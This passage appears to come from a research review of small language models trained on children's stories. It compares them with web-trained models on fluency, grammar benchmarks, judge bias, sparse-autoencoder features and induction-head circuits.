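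The evidence that n-gram diversity explains the models' fluency is weaker. All the low-diversity corpora are machine-written and all the high-diversity ones come from the web, so the two groups also differ in range of topics, consistency of format and amount of noise. Within the machine-written group, diversity makes little difference. LlamaTales-GRE has more than twice as many distinct two-token sequences as LlamaTales-Jr, and small models learn it just as well. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick treat n-gram diversity as a proxy for a broader set of properties that make text predictable. Training on machine-written text with web-like variety would help separate the effects of these properties. The objection doesn't depend on which property is responsible, because in each case the models' fluency comes from training on a narrow corpus.

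### Prompts from other corpora

Models wrote much less coherent text when the opening came from a corpus they weren't trained on. The main exception was that models trained on either TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr, which were generated by the same method for the same audience, kept some of their coherence on openings from the other.

One TinyStories opening introduces Lily, who loves rice. She and her friend Tom find a box in the park with a sign promising a prize. In the continuation from the largest model trained on TinyStories, they open the box and meet a monster, which carries them off to its lair. In the continuation from the model of the same size trained on LlamaTales-GRE, Lily is "skipping plans for her Instagram blog" and later goes out "as a bird". This model had learned from longer sentences and rarer words but could not continue a simple story, whereas a person who can read adult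 fantasy fiction can also follow a story for toddlers. This suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to one genre.

Failures on web text are harder to interpret. Given the start of a notice about military reenactors at a battlefield in Georgia, the largest TinyStories model wrote about a concert in jail and a Lion Opera. The FineWeb model of the same size kept to military subjects, but it invented officers and sent a cavalry battalion to the fort. A tiny model may write nonsense about battlefields whatever it was trained on, so the failure on Lily and the rice is better evidence for the objection. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not train models on mixtures of their corpora, and such models might have been less brittle.

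### Original text is not enough

The models do more than copy their training text. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured n-gram novelty, the share of n-grams in a model's output that never occur in its training text. Suppose the training text is "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog saw the bird", and the model writes "the cat saw the bird". All of its three-word runs appear in the training text, but the four-word run "cat saw the bird" is new, and so is the whole sentence. Models trained on the LlamaTales corpora produced a substantial share of new n-grams, particularly at lengths of three to five tokens.

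Eldan and Li had reached a similar result. They cut off 100 training stories after about 40% of their length and had models finish them. Most of the models' endings were very different from the originals, and most four- and five-token runs in the new text occurred nowhere in TinyStories. For one ending, they show the most similar story in the corpus, which contains 29% of the ending's two-word runs.

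Novelty must be judged together with coherence, since a string of random words would be almost entirely novel. High scores on both show that the models recombine what they have learned, but a model that filled gaps in memorised patterns would also score well. Eldan and Li argue that their models neither copy stories nor reuse them with the names changed. They acknowledge that a model might still follow the abstract plot of a training story while changing all the details, and consider this almost impossible to measure.

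### A judge from the same family

The model that scored coherence and the model that wrote LlamaTales both belong to Meta's Llama 3.1 family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the bias this could cause. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each wrote training answers for the same student model, producing three versions of the student, and then judged those versions against each other. For each pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates the two judges give that student.

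The average scores were between 16% and 28% for pairs with Gemini, but between −0.1% and 1.7% for the pair of GPT-4o and LLaMA. The bias was greatest for the smallest students, possibly because small models learn little beyond surface style. In these experiments, the judge had written the training answers itself. Li and colleagues found that the bias weakens as the judge and the writer become less closely related, so a judge that is only from the same model family as the writer should be less biased.

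Any bias the judge has toward Llama's text cannot explain why adult-level stories are as learnable as children's stories, because the same Llama model wrote both corpora. It could affect the comparison with web text, but the judge showed no obvious preference for its own family. It scored the GPT-written TinyStories at 90.1 and the Llama-written imitation at 89.5, and models trained on TinyStories also had ratios near 1. The judge may still have favoured Llama's text slightly if the GPT stories were better.

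Later measurements of whether judges prefer their own model family are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges picked feedback written by each family, and found that a Llama judge favoured its own by 2.6 percentage points and a Gemma judge by 3.8, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies of models that favour their own answers, and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges being unsure on hard questions. Some bias remained, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded against explicit criteria.

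Another weakness is that Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick checked their coherence scores against a ranking of models by general ability, not against human ratings of coherence. They ranked a Llama model joint first.

The grades in Eldan and Li's study are more exposed to bias. GPT-4 wrote part of the training corpus, and it also graded both the very small models trained on that corpus and the GPT-2 models trained on web text. The GPT-2 completions in the paper are plainly worse, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap in grades, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

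### Grammar tests without a judge

Minimal pairs avoid this problem. These are pairs of sentences that differ in one element, one grammatical and one not, such as "the girl runs" and "the girl run". Without having the model write anything, the tester calculates the probability it assigns to each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Guessing would score 50%. The standard English benchmark, BLiMP, has 67 sets of pairs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that BLiMP's creators generated the sentences from templates and kept only pairs on which people largely agreed.

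Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, ran an early test of this kind on story-trained models. They took 10 million words from each of four sources: TinyStories, transcripts of speech involving young children, classic books, and a mixed corpus from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. These are the percentages of BLiMP pairs each model got right:

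| Model | TinyStories | Child speech | Books | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 18M parameters | 57.5 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2 type, 44M | 57.1 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-2 type, 97M | 59.1 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama type, 20M | 51.1 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 62.8 |

At 97 million parameters, the story-trained model scores 9 points above chance and the model trained on the mixed corpus scores 16 above. The 44-million-parameter model, which has the same architecture as one of Eldan and Li's, does no better. Reading level again explains little, since TinyStories and the mixed corpus have almost identical scores on a standard readability formula (105.2 and 105.9). But the mixed corpus contains several kinds of text, and this variety seems to help a small model learn grammar even though it makes the corpus harder to imitate.

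The study has several limits, most of which Yam and Paek point out. Ten million words is less than 3% of TinyStories. They trained every model for only four passes and with the same settings, which may have suited some corpora better than others. BLiMP also tests constructions that rarely appear in stories for young children.

Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, tested whether more text would help. They trained Llama-type models with 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on 2 million to 160 million tokens of either TinyStories or a larger BabyLM corpus, and repeated each run three times. At 160 million tokens, the story-trained models scored between 61% and 63% on BLiMP, and the BabyLM models scored between 71% and 73%. The story-trained models stopped improving at about 64 million tokens, and training on all of TinyStories brought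 no significant gain. The small sample in the earlier study therefore does not explain the gap.

The average hides large differences between constructions. The table gives results for the 91-million-parameter models at 160 million tokens, with a simplified example of each kind of pair:

| Grammatical / ungrammatical | TinyStories | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| Tom thinks that **he** / **himself** won | 100% | 100% |
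| the girl **hid** / **hidden** the toy | 92% | 87% |
| this **dog** / **dogs** | 80% | 98% |
| Lily hurt **herself** / **himself** | 79% | 93% |
| the girl **runs** / **run** | 62% | 87% |
| the picture of the dogs **is** / **are** nice | 40% | 69% |

On the last row, the story-trained model scores below chance, so it prefers the ungrammatical sentence more often than not. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would do the same. The weak result on "the girl runs" may be because many of the stories are in the past tense, where most English verbs have one form for singular and plural ("the dog ran", "the dogs ran"). Such stories contain many irregular past forms, on which the story-trained model beats the BabyLM model, but few verbs that show agreement.

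### Unfamiliar words or missing grammar?

Some BLiMP scores reflect vocabulary more than grammar. In one set, the correct sentence has an adjective like "fun" and the incorrect one an adjective like "likely", as in "the game was fun to play" and "the game was likely to play". The story-trained model scores 70% on this set and the BabyLM model 42%. In a companion set, "likely" is correct and "fun" is not, as in "Tom was likely to help Lily". There the story-trained model scores 46% and the BabyLM model 87%. A model that simply gave higher probability to words common in its training data would show this pattern, since "fun" is much more common than "likely" in children's stories. BLiMP's sentences can also be odd in meaning, and *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) describes them as unnatural even when they are grammatical.

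The gap shrinks when the test uses simpler words. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) had GPT-4 write a corpus of conversations inspired by TinyStories, with central characters aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. They trained GPT-2 models on about 29 million words from each of several corpora and tested them on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs designed for models of child-directed language. Models trained on the synthetic conversations scored 78.5%, about the same as those trained on Wikipedia (78.2%) and below those trained on the BabyLM mixture (82.9%). Synthetic text for children can therefore teach as much of this grammar as an encyclopaedia. The result may not apply fully to TinyStories, because conversations with teenagers are more varied than stories for toddlers.

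In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) controlled for vocabulary more strictly. They compared models trained on speech to young children with models trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia. The better corpus depended on the test. In English, the GPT-2-type models tied on BLiMP at 61%, the child-speech model scored higher on Zorro (76% to 69%), and the Wikipedia model scored higher on an existing test of subject–verb agreement (71% to 60%).

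They then built a new agreement test from words that occur in both corpora, both common and rare. The two sentences in each pair have the same verb form but different subjects, as in "the farmer arrives" and "the farmers arrives", so a model can't score better by favoring verb forms it has seen more often. The English child-speech models scored 63%, and the Wikipedia models scored 72% or 75%, depending on which corpus the test's word frequencies came from. The Wikipedia models also scored higher in French and German.

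Speech to toddlers differs from written stories but is similarly repetitive. In the English child-directed speech, 28% of three-word runs were distinct, compared with 68% in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memory when text is repetitive but must form more general rules when it is varied. Given this result, unfamiliar words probably don't explain the whole TinyStories gap.

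Work on Romanian supports the same conclusion. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) compares small models trained on captions from children's programmes with models trained on other BabyLM-style text, and concludes that books are a better source for learning grammar.

### Competence in a small language

Defenders of the original claim can reply that these tests are too demanding, since a four-year-old can speak English without ever having heard of a cavalry battalion. Eldan and Li restricted the language of TinyStories on purpose, so they can argue that testers should judge a model by how well it uses the language it learned.

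Eldan and Li's evidence for this kind of competence comes mainly from prompts they wrote themselves. They checked that the prompt about Tom, Jane and the soup shared no run of six tokens with the corpus, so the model could not have continued it by recalling a long passage. Other prompts require an inference. In one, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother refuses, "so instead she asked". Models with 28 and 33 million parameters continued with "her dad for a cat". A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that she asked her mother for a dog again, and the much larger GPT-2 XL wrote that she received a Chihuahua.

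On a plain reading, the 33-million-parameter model with four layers gives a sensible answer to eight of the nine reasoning prompts. In the other prompt, Jack's mother is out and his father is at home, but the model has Jack say hello to his mother. The 28-million-parameter model gets that prompt right but fails two that the first model passes. Such differences mean little with only nine prompts. A right answer can also come from a shortcut. A model might produce "cat" because the prompt has just ruled out "dog", or because "cat" often follows "her dad for a". Swapping the two animals in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

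Eldan and Li also tested whether models can combine instructions in a new way. They made a version of the corpus in which instructions come before each story. Some gave a summary and some listed words to include, but none did both. They then gave a 33-million-parameter model trained on this version the words "come", "road" and "sad", along with a summary in which a bus envies a shiny new car, has an operation to go faster, and becomes the car's friend. The model's story uses all three words and ends in friendship, but leaves out the operation. This is evidence of some flexibility, although it is a single published example and the model had seen each kind of instruction separately in training.

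Results after further training also favour the defence. Paraskeva and colleagues trained their models on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark that includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The 91-million-parameter models averaged 69.1% when first trained on TinyStories and 69.8% when first trained on BabyLM, so stories prepared them almost as well for these tasks. But the models had also learned from examples of each task, so the scores do not measure what they knew from stories alone.

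The restricted language of the training stories can explain why a model fails on "likely" if it has never seen the word, or why it cannot continue a notice about a battlefield. It is a weaker explanation for errors on "this dogs" or "Lily hurt himself", since dogs and girls called Lily are common in toddlers' stories. BLiMP's own sentences use harder words than these simplified examples, so the scores may understate how well the models handle familiar words. A fair test would apply the same grammatical rules to words and sentence types that are common in TinyStories, and include combinations that the corpus lacks.

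### What the models can be said to know

If knowing English means being able to write new, grammatical and mostly coherent stories of a familiar kind, the better story-trained models know it. The novelty of their stories and their responses to hand-written prompts are good enough evidence that they do more than retrieve passages. The larger ones can also keep track of people and objects and make simple inferences, though unreliably.

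If knowing English means having rules of grammar that apply whatever the words, tiny models know it only partly. They handle some constructions almost perfectly and get others wrong more often than random guessing would. In Paraskeva and colleagues' experiments, training on more stories of the same kind did not correct this, so the variety of the text, and not only its quantity, appears to limit what the models learn.

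If knowing English means being able to use it across subjects and genres, the evidence suggests that tiny models trained on stories do not know it. People usually mean this when they say that a web-scale model knows English. Tiny models trained on web text do not know English in this sense either, so the story-trained models' failures cannot all be due to the stories.

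## Do story-trained and web-trained models represent the same features?

The tests discussed so far compare the text models generate and the probabilities they assign to sentences. Two models can perform alike on these tests and still work differently inside, so researchers also compare their internal features. No published study appears to have directly matched the features of a story-trained model with those of a web-trained one. The indirect evidence comes from single neurons, the weights of story-trained models, and comparisons among web-trained models.

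### Neurons and attention heads in tiny models

Eldan and Li ran a story-trained model with one million parameters on 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, and listed the tokens that most activated individual neurons. They began with the first two neurons of the second-to-last layer, which was effectively a random choice because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. One neuron responded to pronouns acting as the subject of a sentence, and the other to the action. The first neuron of another layer responded to adjectives. They selected one more neuron because it had the highest activation in the whole model, and it responded when the protagonist first appeared.

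TinyStories examined attention heads in a single-layer model, where no later layer reworks the heads' output before the prediction. In one head, most words attended to the characters' names, Tom and Lucy. In another, "the" and "a" attended to "banana". This included the "the" in "the park", but the model still wrote "park" next, so a head can have a readable pattern without determining the next word.

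Eldan and Li suggest that small models are easier to interpret because they are small. Their comparison with GPT-2 XL, in which two of its neurons had no apparent role, weakly supports this. They ran GPT-2 XL on the same children's stories, where a neuron that responds to computer code or legal citations would look meaningless. They also took GPT-2 XL's neurons from about a quarter of the way through the model, but most of the small model's neurons from near the end.

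Small size could also make a model harder to read. A model that needs more features than it has neurons can spread each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features, which researchers call superposition. On the same text, a model with fewer neurons should have more of this overlap. The readable neurons may therefore owe more to the stories, which require fewer features, than to the models' size. Alternatively, a tiny model may only have room for the most common distinctions, such as parts of speech, which people recognise at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of five-layer models trained on TinyStories, is consistent with both explanations. The models' neurons specialise in surface grammar, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, and according to the paper, models of that scale cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

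### Traces of the corpus in the weights

Finke and colleagues compared two one-layer models, one trained on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, by reading their weights. In most transformers this is difficult, because the feed-forward layer passes its values through a function whose effect depends on the input. Their models use a bilinear layer instead, which computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$, and $u_o$ the list of numbers the model uses to score output token $o$. In simplified form, and leaving attention out, the layer's contribution to the score of $o$ after $i$ is

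$$B_{i \to o} = u_o^{\top} P\,\big[(W e_i) \odot (V e_i)\big],$$

where $W$, $V$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Everything on the right is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can fill in the whole matrix without running the model on any text.

The matrix has about 10 million entries. Most follow a bell curve, but a long tail of outliers marks pairs that are especially important to the model. In both models, many outliers join two pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model has more outliers that join two whole words. Its strongest outlier is "once" after the token that marks the start of a text, and "upon" after "once" ranks 70th. Roughly 6 to 10% of the outliers involve stray characters that encoding errors left in TinyStories.

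This is direct evidence that a model's weights reflect its training corpus, including the corpus's typographical errors. But it concerns the simplest thing a model learns, which is what token tends to follow another. A matrix of these relationships is bound to reflect common word pairs, and it could differ between two models whose more abstract features are the same. Both models were trained on stories, so the comparison does not show how much a web-trained model would differ.

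### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Superposition makes single neurons a poor unit of comparison. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. The autoencoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = D f(x) + b_d.$$

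ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_j(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column $d_j$ of the matrix $D$ is that feature's direction. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in $x$. In the version that Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

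The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder has to represent each token with few features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. For "dog" in "the happy dog ran", the result might be 3 times an "animal" direction plus 1 times a "subject of the sentence" direction, with thousands of other features at zero. Another common version has no activation penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

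The number of active features depends on how familiar the text is. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories and fitted an autoencoder to each layer. They added typos to the stories, which originally have almost none. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 than clean stories did. Typos in exam questions also raised the count in Llama 3.1 8B, a web-trained model. Features that become active when a story-trained model reads a web page may therefore reflect unfamiliar input rather than concepts the model learned.

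### Matching features between two models

Two models number their features differently and use different internal coordinates, so "feature 12" or a direction in one has no meaning in the other. What they can share is text. A researcher runs both on the same passages and checks which features are active on the same tokens. One measure, from Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, is

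$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2} \times \sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}},$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of the two features on token $t$, and each sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that on four tokens one feature has activations 2, 0, 1, 0 and the other 1, 0, 2, 0. The similarity is $(2 + 2)/(\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}) = 0.8$. If the two were never active together it would be 0.

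When researchers fit two autoencoders to the same layer of the same model, they can instead compare the features' directions, using the cosine of the angle between them. The two measures can disagree. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, and that features with directions at right angles can have exactly proportional activations.

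The matching rule also affects the result. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses three rules, each with a main similarity threshold of 0.7. The loosest counts a feature as matched if any feature in the other set is similar enough, so several features can share one partner. A stricter rule requires two features to be each other's best match. The third pairs features one at a time, starting with the most similar pair, and uses each feature at most once.

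Even clearly related features can match only partially, which a yes-or-no comparison would hide. Suvorikova and colleagues fitted autoencoders to TinyStories-1M from different random seeds and divided each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other autoencoder. In one related pair, both features responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second feature's activity.

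*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares whole sets of features. It first pairs features whose activations are correlated, then applies SVCCA, which keeps the main axes of variation in each set of feature directions and finds the linear transformations that make the two sets correlate best. A score near 1 means that the paired features are arranged in much the same way, which is a weaker claim than that the two models have the same features.

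### How well do repeated runs agree?

If two autoencoders fitted to one model share only a third of their features, two different models cannot be expected to share much more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this agreement depends on the amount of data. They fitted autoencoders to one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a web-trained model from Google, and compared each with a reference autoencoder that had seen 500 million tokens. A feature counted as shared if it had the same one-to-one partner by its encoder weights and by its direction, with a cosine above 0.7 on both:

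| Tokens used | Shared features, ReLU type | Shared features, BatchTopK type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The small autoencoders rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not guarantee the same features. Agreement between independent runs may be lower still, because the runs compared in the paper may have started from the same weights. In two of its three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely otherwise. In earlier work summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that changing only the seed produces substantially different features.

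The third example pair from Ghosh and colleagues shows that features matched at a low similarity threshold can be unrelated. At an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the matching paired a feature for cancer and other medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. At 0.8 or above, both features responded to comparatives followed by "than".

Story-trained models may give more repeatable features than web-trained ones. Lan and colleagues fitted two autoencoders with different seeds to a one-layer TinyStories model. These reached an SVCCA score of 0.94, and their paired directions had an average cosine of 0.9. On Pythia-70m, a small web-trained model, two seeds averaged only 0.376 when compared layer by layer. The autoencoders were trained on similar amounts of text, about 120 million tokens for the story-trained model and 100 million for Pythia. But they differed in type and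 number of features, and Pythia has six layers rather than one, so the gap could come from any of these differences as well as from the corpus.

Other results for story-trained models are less clear. Suvorikova and colleagues gave each autoencoder for TinyStories-1M only 64 features. The average similarity of matched activity across seeds was just under 0.5, although smoothing in their calculation lowers that figure. They also studied TinyStories-33M and two web-trained models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and found that strongly active features were more repeatable than weakly active ones in all three. The weakest features, which together had about 10% of the total activity as measured by its average square, accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch, depending on the model. The strongest features had about half of the total activity but accounted for only 16 to 29% of the mismatch.

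### Features shared by web-trained models

Universality is the idea that different models arrive at similar internal representations. Lan and colleagues tested it on pairs of web-trained models that split text into the same tokens, using passages from OpenWebText. They removed features that respond to punctuation, spaces or padding, feature pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features shared one partner. About 20% of the feature pairs typically remained.

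The remaining features were often arranged similarly. A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A stricter measure, which tests whether features that lie close together in one model also do so in the other, gave only 0.195. Layers near the middle of each model matched best. For a layer of Pythia-70m and one of Pythia-160m, emotion features scored 0.83 and calendar features 0.65, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for random pairings. Both groups of concepts also occur in children's stories. In two Gemma models, however, country features did not match significantly better than chance.

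Learned structure seems to explain most of the similarity between trained models. Similar input text could also lead autoencoders to find similar features, whatever the model has learned, since autoencoders fitted to models with random weights do produce readable features, mostly for single tokens. Lan and colleagues tested this by comparing the trained Pythia-70m with a copy whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and the scores were very low.

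The scores cover only a selected fifth of the features, and they are comparable only within one set-up. The score between two Gemma models (0.70) is higher than the score between two runs on the same Pythia model (0.376), so scores from different set-ups can't be used to rank models by similarity. The Pythia comparison used autoencoders trained on far less data, and Lan and colleagues found that such autoencoders capture features less well. A score for a story-trained and a web-trained model would mean little without a baseline from the same set-up.

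*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) fits a single autoencoder to the activity of four language models. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest of 32,768 features. The sets chosen for two models shared about 24 features, an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 when measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. The overlap was similar for a fifth model, OLMo, which the autoencoder was not trained on. However, adapters first translate each model's activity into a common space, and this translation may itself create part of the agreement.

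### The autoencoder's own training text

An autoencoder is also trained on text, so a difference between two sets of features may come from that text rather than from the models. Lan and colleagues compared two sets of autoencoders for Pythia-70m, one trained on the Pile and one on RedPajama, both broad collections of text. The features were similar in layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common in layers 2 and 4. The Pile autoencoders were trained on about 80 times as much text, which may explain part of the mismatch, but results were also mixed for autoencoders trained on equal amounts of RedPajama and OpenWebText.

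An autoencoder trained on narrow text can find features that one trained on broad text misses. Muhamed and colleagues took an autoencoder for the web-trained model Gemma-2b and, without changing the model itself, trained the autoencoder further on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text selected from OpenWebText. Its features then covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than the features of an autoencoder trained further on all of OpenWebText.

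Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of basic features, each present in a certain share of inputs. Under further conditions, they prove that a good autoencoder with room for $m$ features recovers any basic feature $i$ whose share $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{r>m} p_{(r)},$$

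where $p_{(r)}$ is the share of the $r$-th most common feature and $C$ is a constant. In other words, a feature has to be common enough compared with everything the autoencoder has no room for. Two autoencoders trained on different text should then agree on the features that are common in both.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With a standard method that looks for the main axes of variation in the data, the overlap was at most 15%, and usually about 1%. If the theory also held for text-generating models, two autoencoders fitted to the same model, one on stories and one on web pages, would share features such as pronouns, family members and emotions. But Peng and colleagues compare autoencoders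 within one model at a time, and their theory does not show that two language models trained on different text have the same basic features.

### What a direct comparison would need

Suvorikova and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They applied the same method to story-trained and web-trained models, but matched features only within each model.

A researcher could start with two published models, TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small. They have the same width and split text into the same tokens, so the researcher could run both on the same passages and match their features token by token. But the models differ in depth and size as well as in training data. A better-controlled experiment would train two tiny models with the same design on equal numbers of tokens, one on stories and one on web text, and repeat each run with several seeds.

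The autoencoders should have the same type and size and be trained on the same mixture of stories and web pages. Otherwise, apparent differences between the models' features could come from the autoencoders' own training text. The researcher would then match features one-to-one by activation, separately on stories and on web pages. Features may fail to match on web pages only because the story-trained model is reading unfamiliar text, so stories would be the fairer test of shared features.

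Two controls would make the result interpretable. The first is the match rate between models trained on the same corpus with different seeds. If two story-trained models share 40% of their features, and a story-trained and a web-trained model share 30%, then changing the corpus reduces the achievable match rate by a quarter. This is very different from concluding that 70% of features fail to transfer. The second control is a pair of models with random weights, used to remove matches that come from the text alone.

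A feature's activations could match in the two models even if the models use it differently. To test for this, a researcher could remove the feature from each model and compare how the predictions change. Testing whether several features work together in the same way would require comparing the models' circuits.

### Features that stories cannot teach

Some features of web-trained models respond to text that simple stories do not contain, and a story-trained model has no way to learn them:

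- **Code and markup.** In Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found features for code snippets, formatting symbols and the typesetting language LaTeX.
- **Specialist subjects.** The same model had features for medical research and statistical expressions. Features for citations and legal references would also need text of that kind.
- **Particular people, places and works.** Peng and colleagues found a feature for the jazz musician John Coltrane in an embedding model, nested under broader ones for jazz and music. Muhamed and colleagues mention features for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco, found in a large commercial model.

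General facts are less clear-cut, because the stories contain a few. One of Eldan and Li's story-trained models output English as the language of France, but their four-layer model with 33 million parameters output French, and also output worms and bugs when asked about birds' food. A story-trained model could therefore have features for some everyday facts, but not for most of what an encyclopaedia covers.

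Even a word that occurs in both corpora may have fewer meanings in stories. In a small autoencoder, Peng and colleagues found one feature that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A larger autoencoder had separate features for these meanings. A model whose training data used "transform" only in stories about magic would have none of these meanings to separate. Its feature for the word could match the web-trained model's on every story and still cover only a small part of what the web-trained model represents.

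Claims about features that seem specific to stories need more caution. Web text includes fiction, so a web-trained model may well represent the first appearance of a protagonist or the moral at the end of a tale. But these events are rare on the web, and an autoencoder trained on general text could miss them, just as one missed rare physics terms. A feature's absence from the autoencoder would therefore not show that the model lacks it.

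## Do the same circuits form in both kinds of model?

One well-studied circuit in language models centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a story has mentioned a blue kite, and the word "blue" comes up again. "Kite" is now a likely next word, even if "blue kite" was rare in the training text. On the sequence "blue kite fell blue", the circuit works in two steps:

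| Position | Token | Step 1: information added | Step 2: does it follow "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | kite | follows "blue" | yes |
| 3 | fell | follows "kite" | no |
| 4 | blue | follows "fell" | no |

In step 1, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the list of numbers at the current position. In step 2, which happens in a later layer, the induction head attends from the final "blue" mostly to the position after an earlier "blue" and copies the token there, "kite", into the prediction.

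The circuit needs at least two layers because "kite" and the second "blue" start with no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. In experiments in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model developed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second, while single-layer models failed the task. The one-layer story-trained models that Eldan and Li describe therefore cannot contain this circuit.

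To find induction heads, researchers usually repeat a sequence of random tokens and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the repeated sequence by recalling a stock phrase such as "once upon a time". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages this attention over 1,000 sequences to give each head a score between 0 and 1.

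### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

The numbering of heads, like that of features, is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which circuits in two models might still correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads in each do the same job |
| Developmental | The heads form at a similar point in training |
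| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | The heads interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activity |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. Induction heads correspond well across models by these criteria. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar stages of training and always depend on a previous-token head. Their position is less consistent. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found them in the last layer of small models with only attention heads, but mostly before the halfway point in models with 24 or 40 layers.

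To test the scheme, Trott measured previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of web-trained models. The test covered nine training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a passage of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average

$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1},$$

where $a_t$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $t$ to the token before it. A head that always attended one token back would score 1.

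Strong previous-token heads formed at a similar stage of training in every run, but not always in the same layer. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. The highest scores rose with model size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the prediction. All the models learned from the same data, so the results don't show how the training text affects these heads.

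### The same computation in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They estimated how much each connection matters, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activity in every other connection with activity from an altered prompt in which Mary gives the drink.

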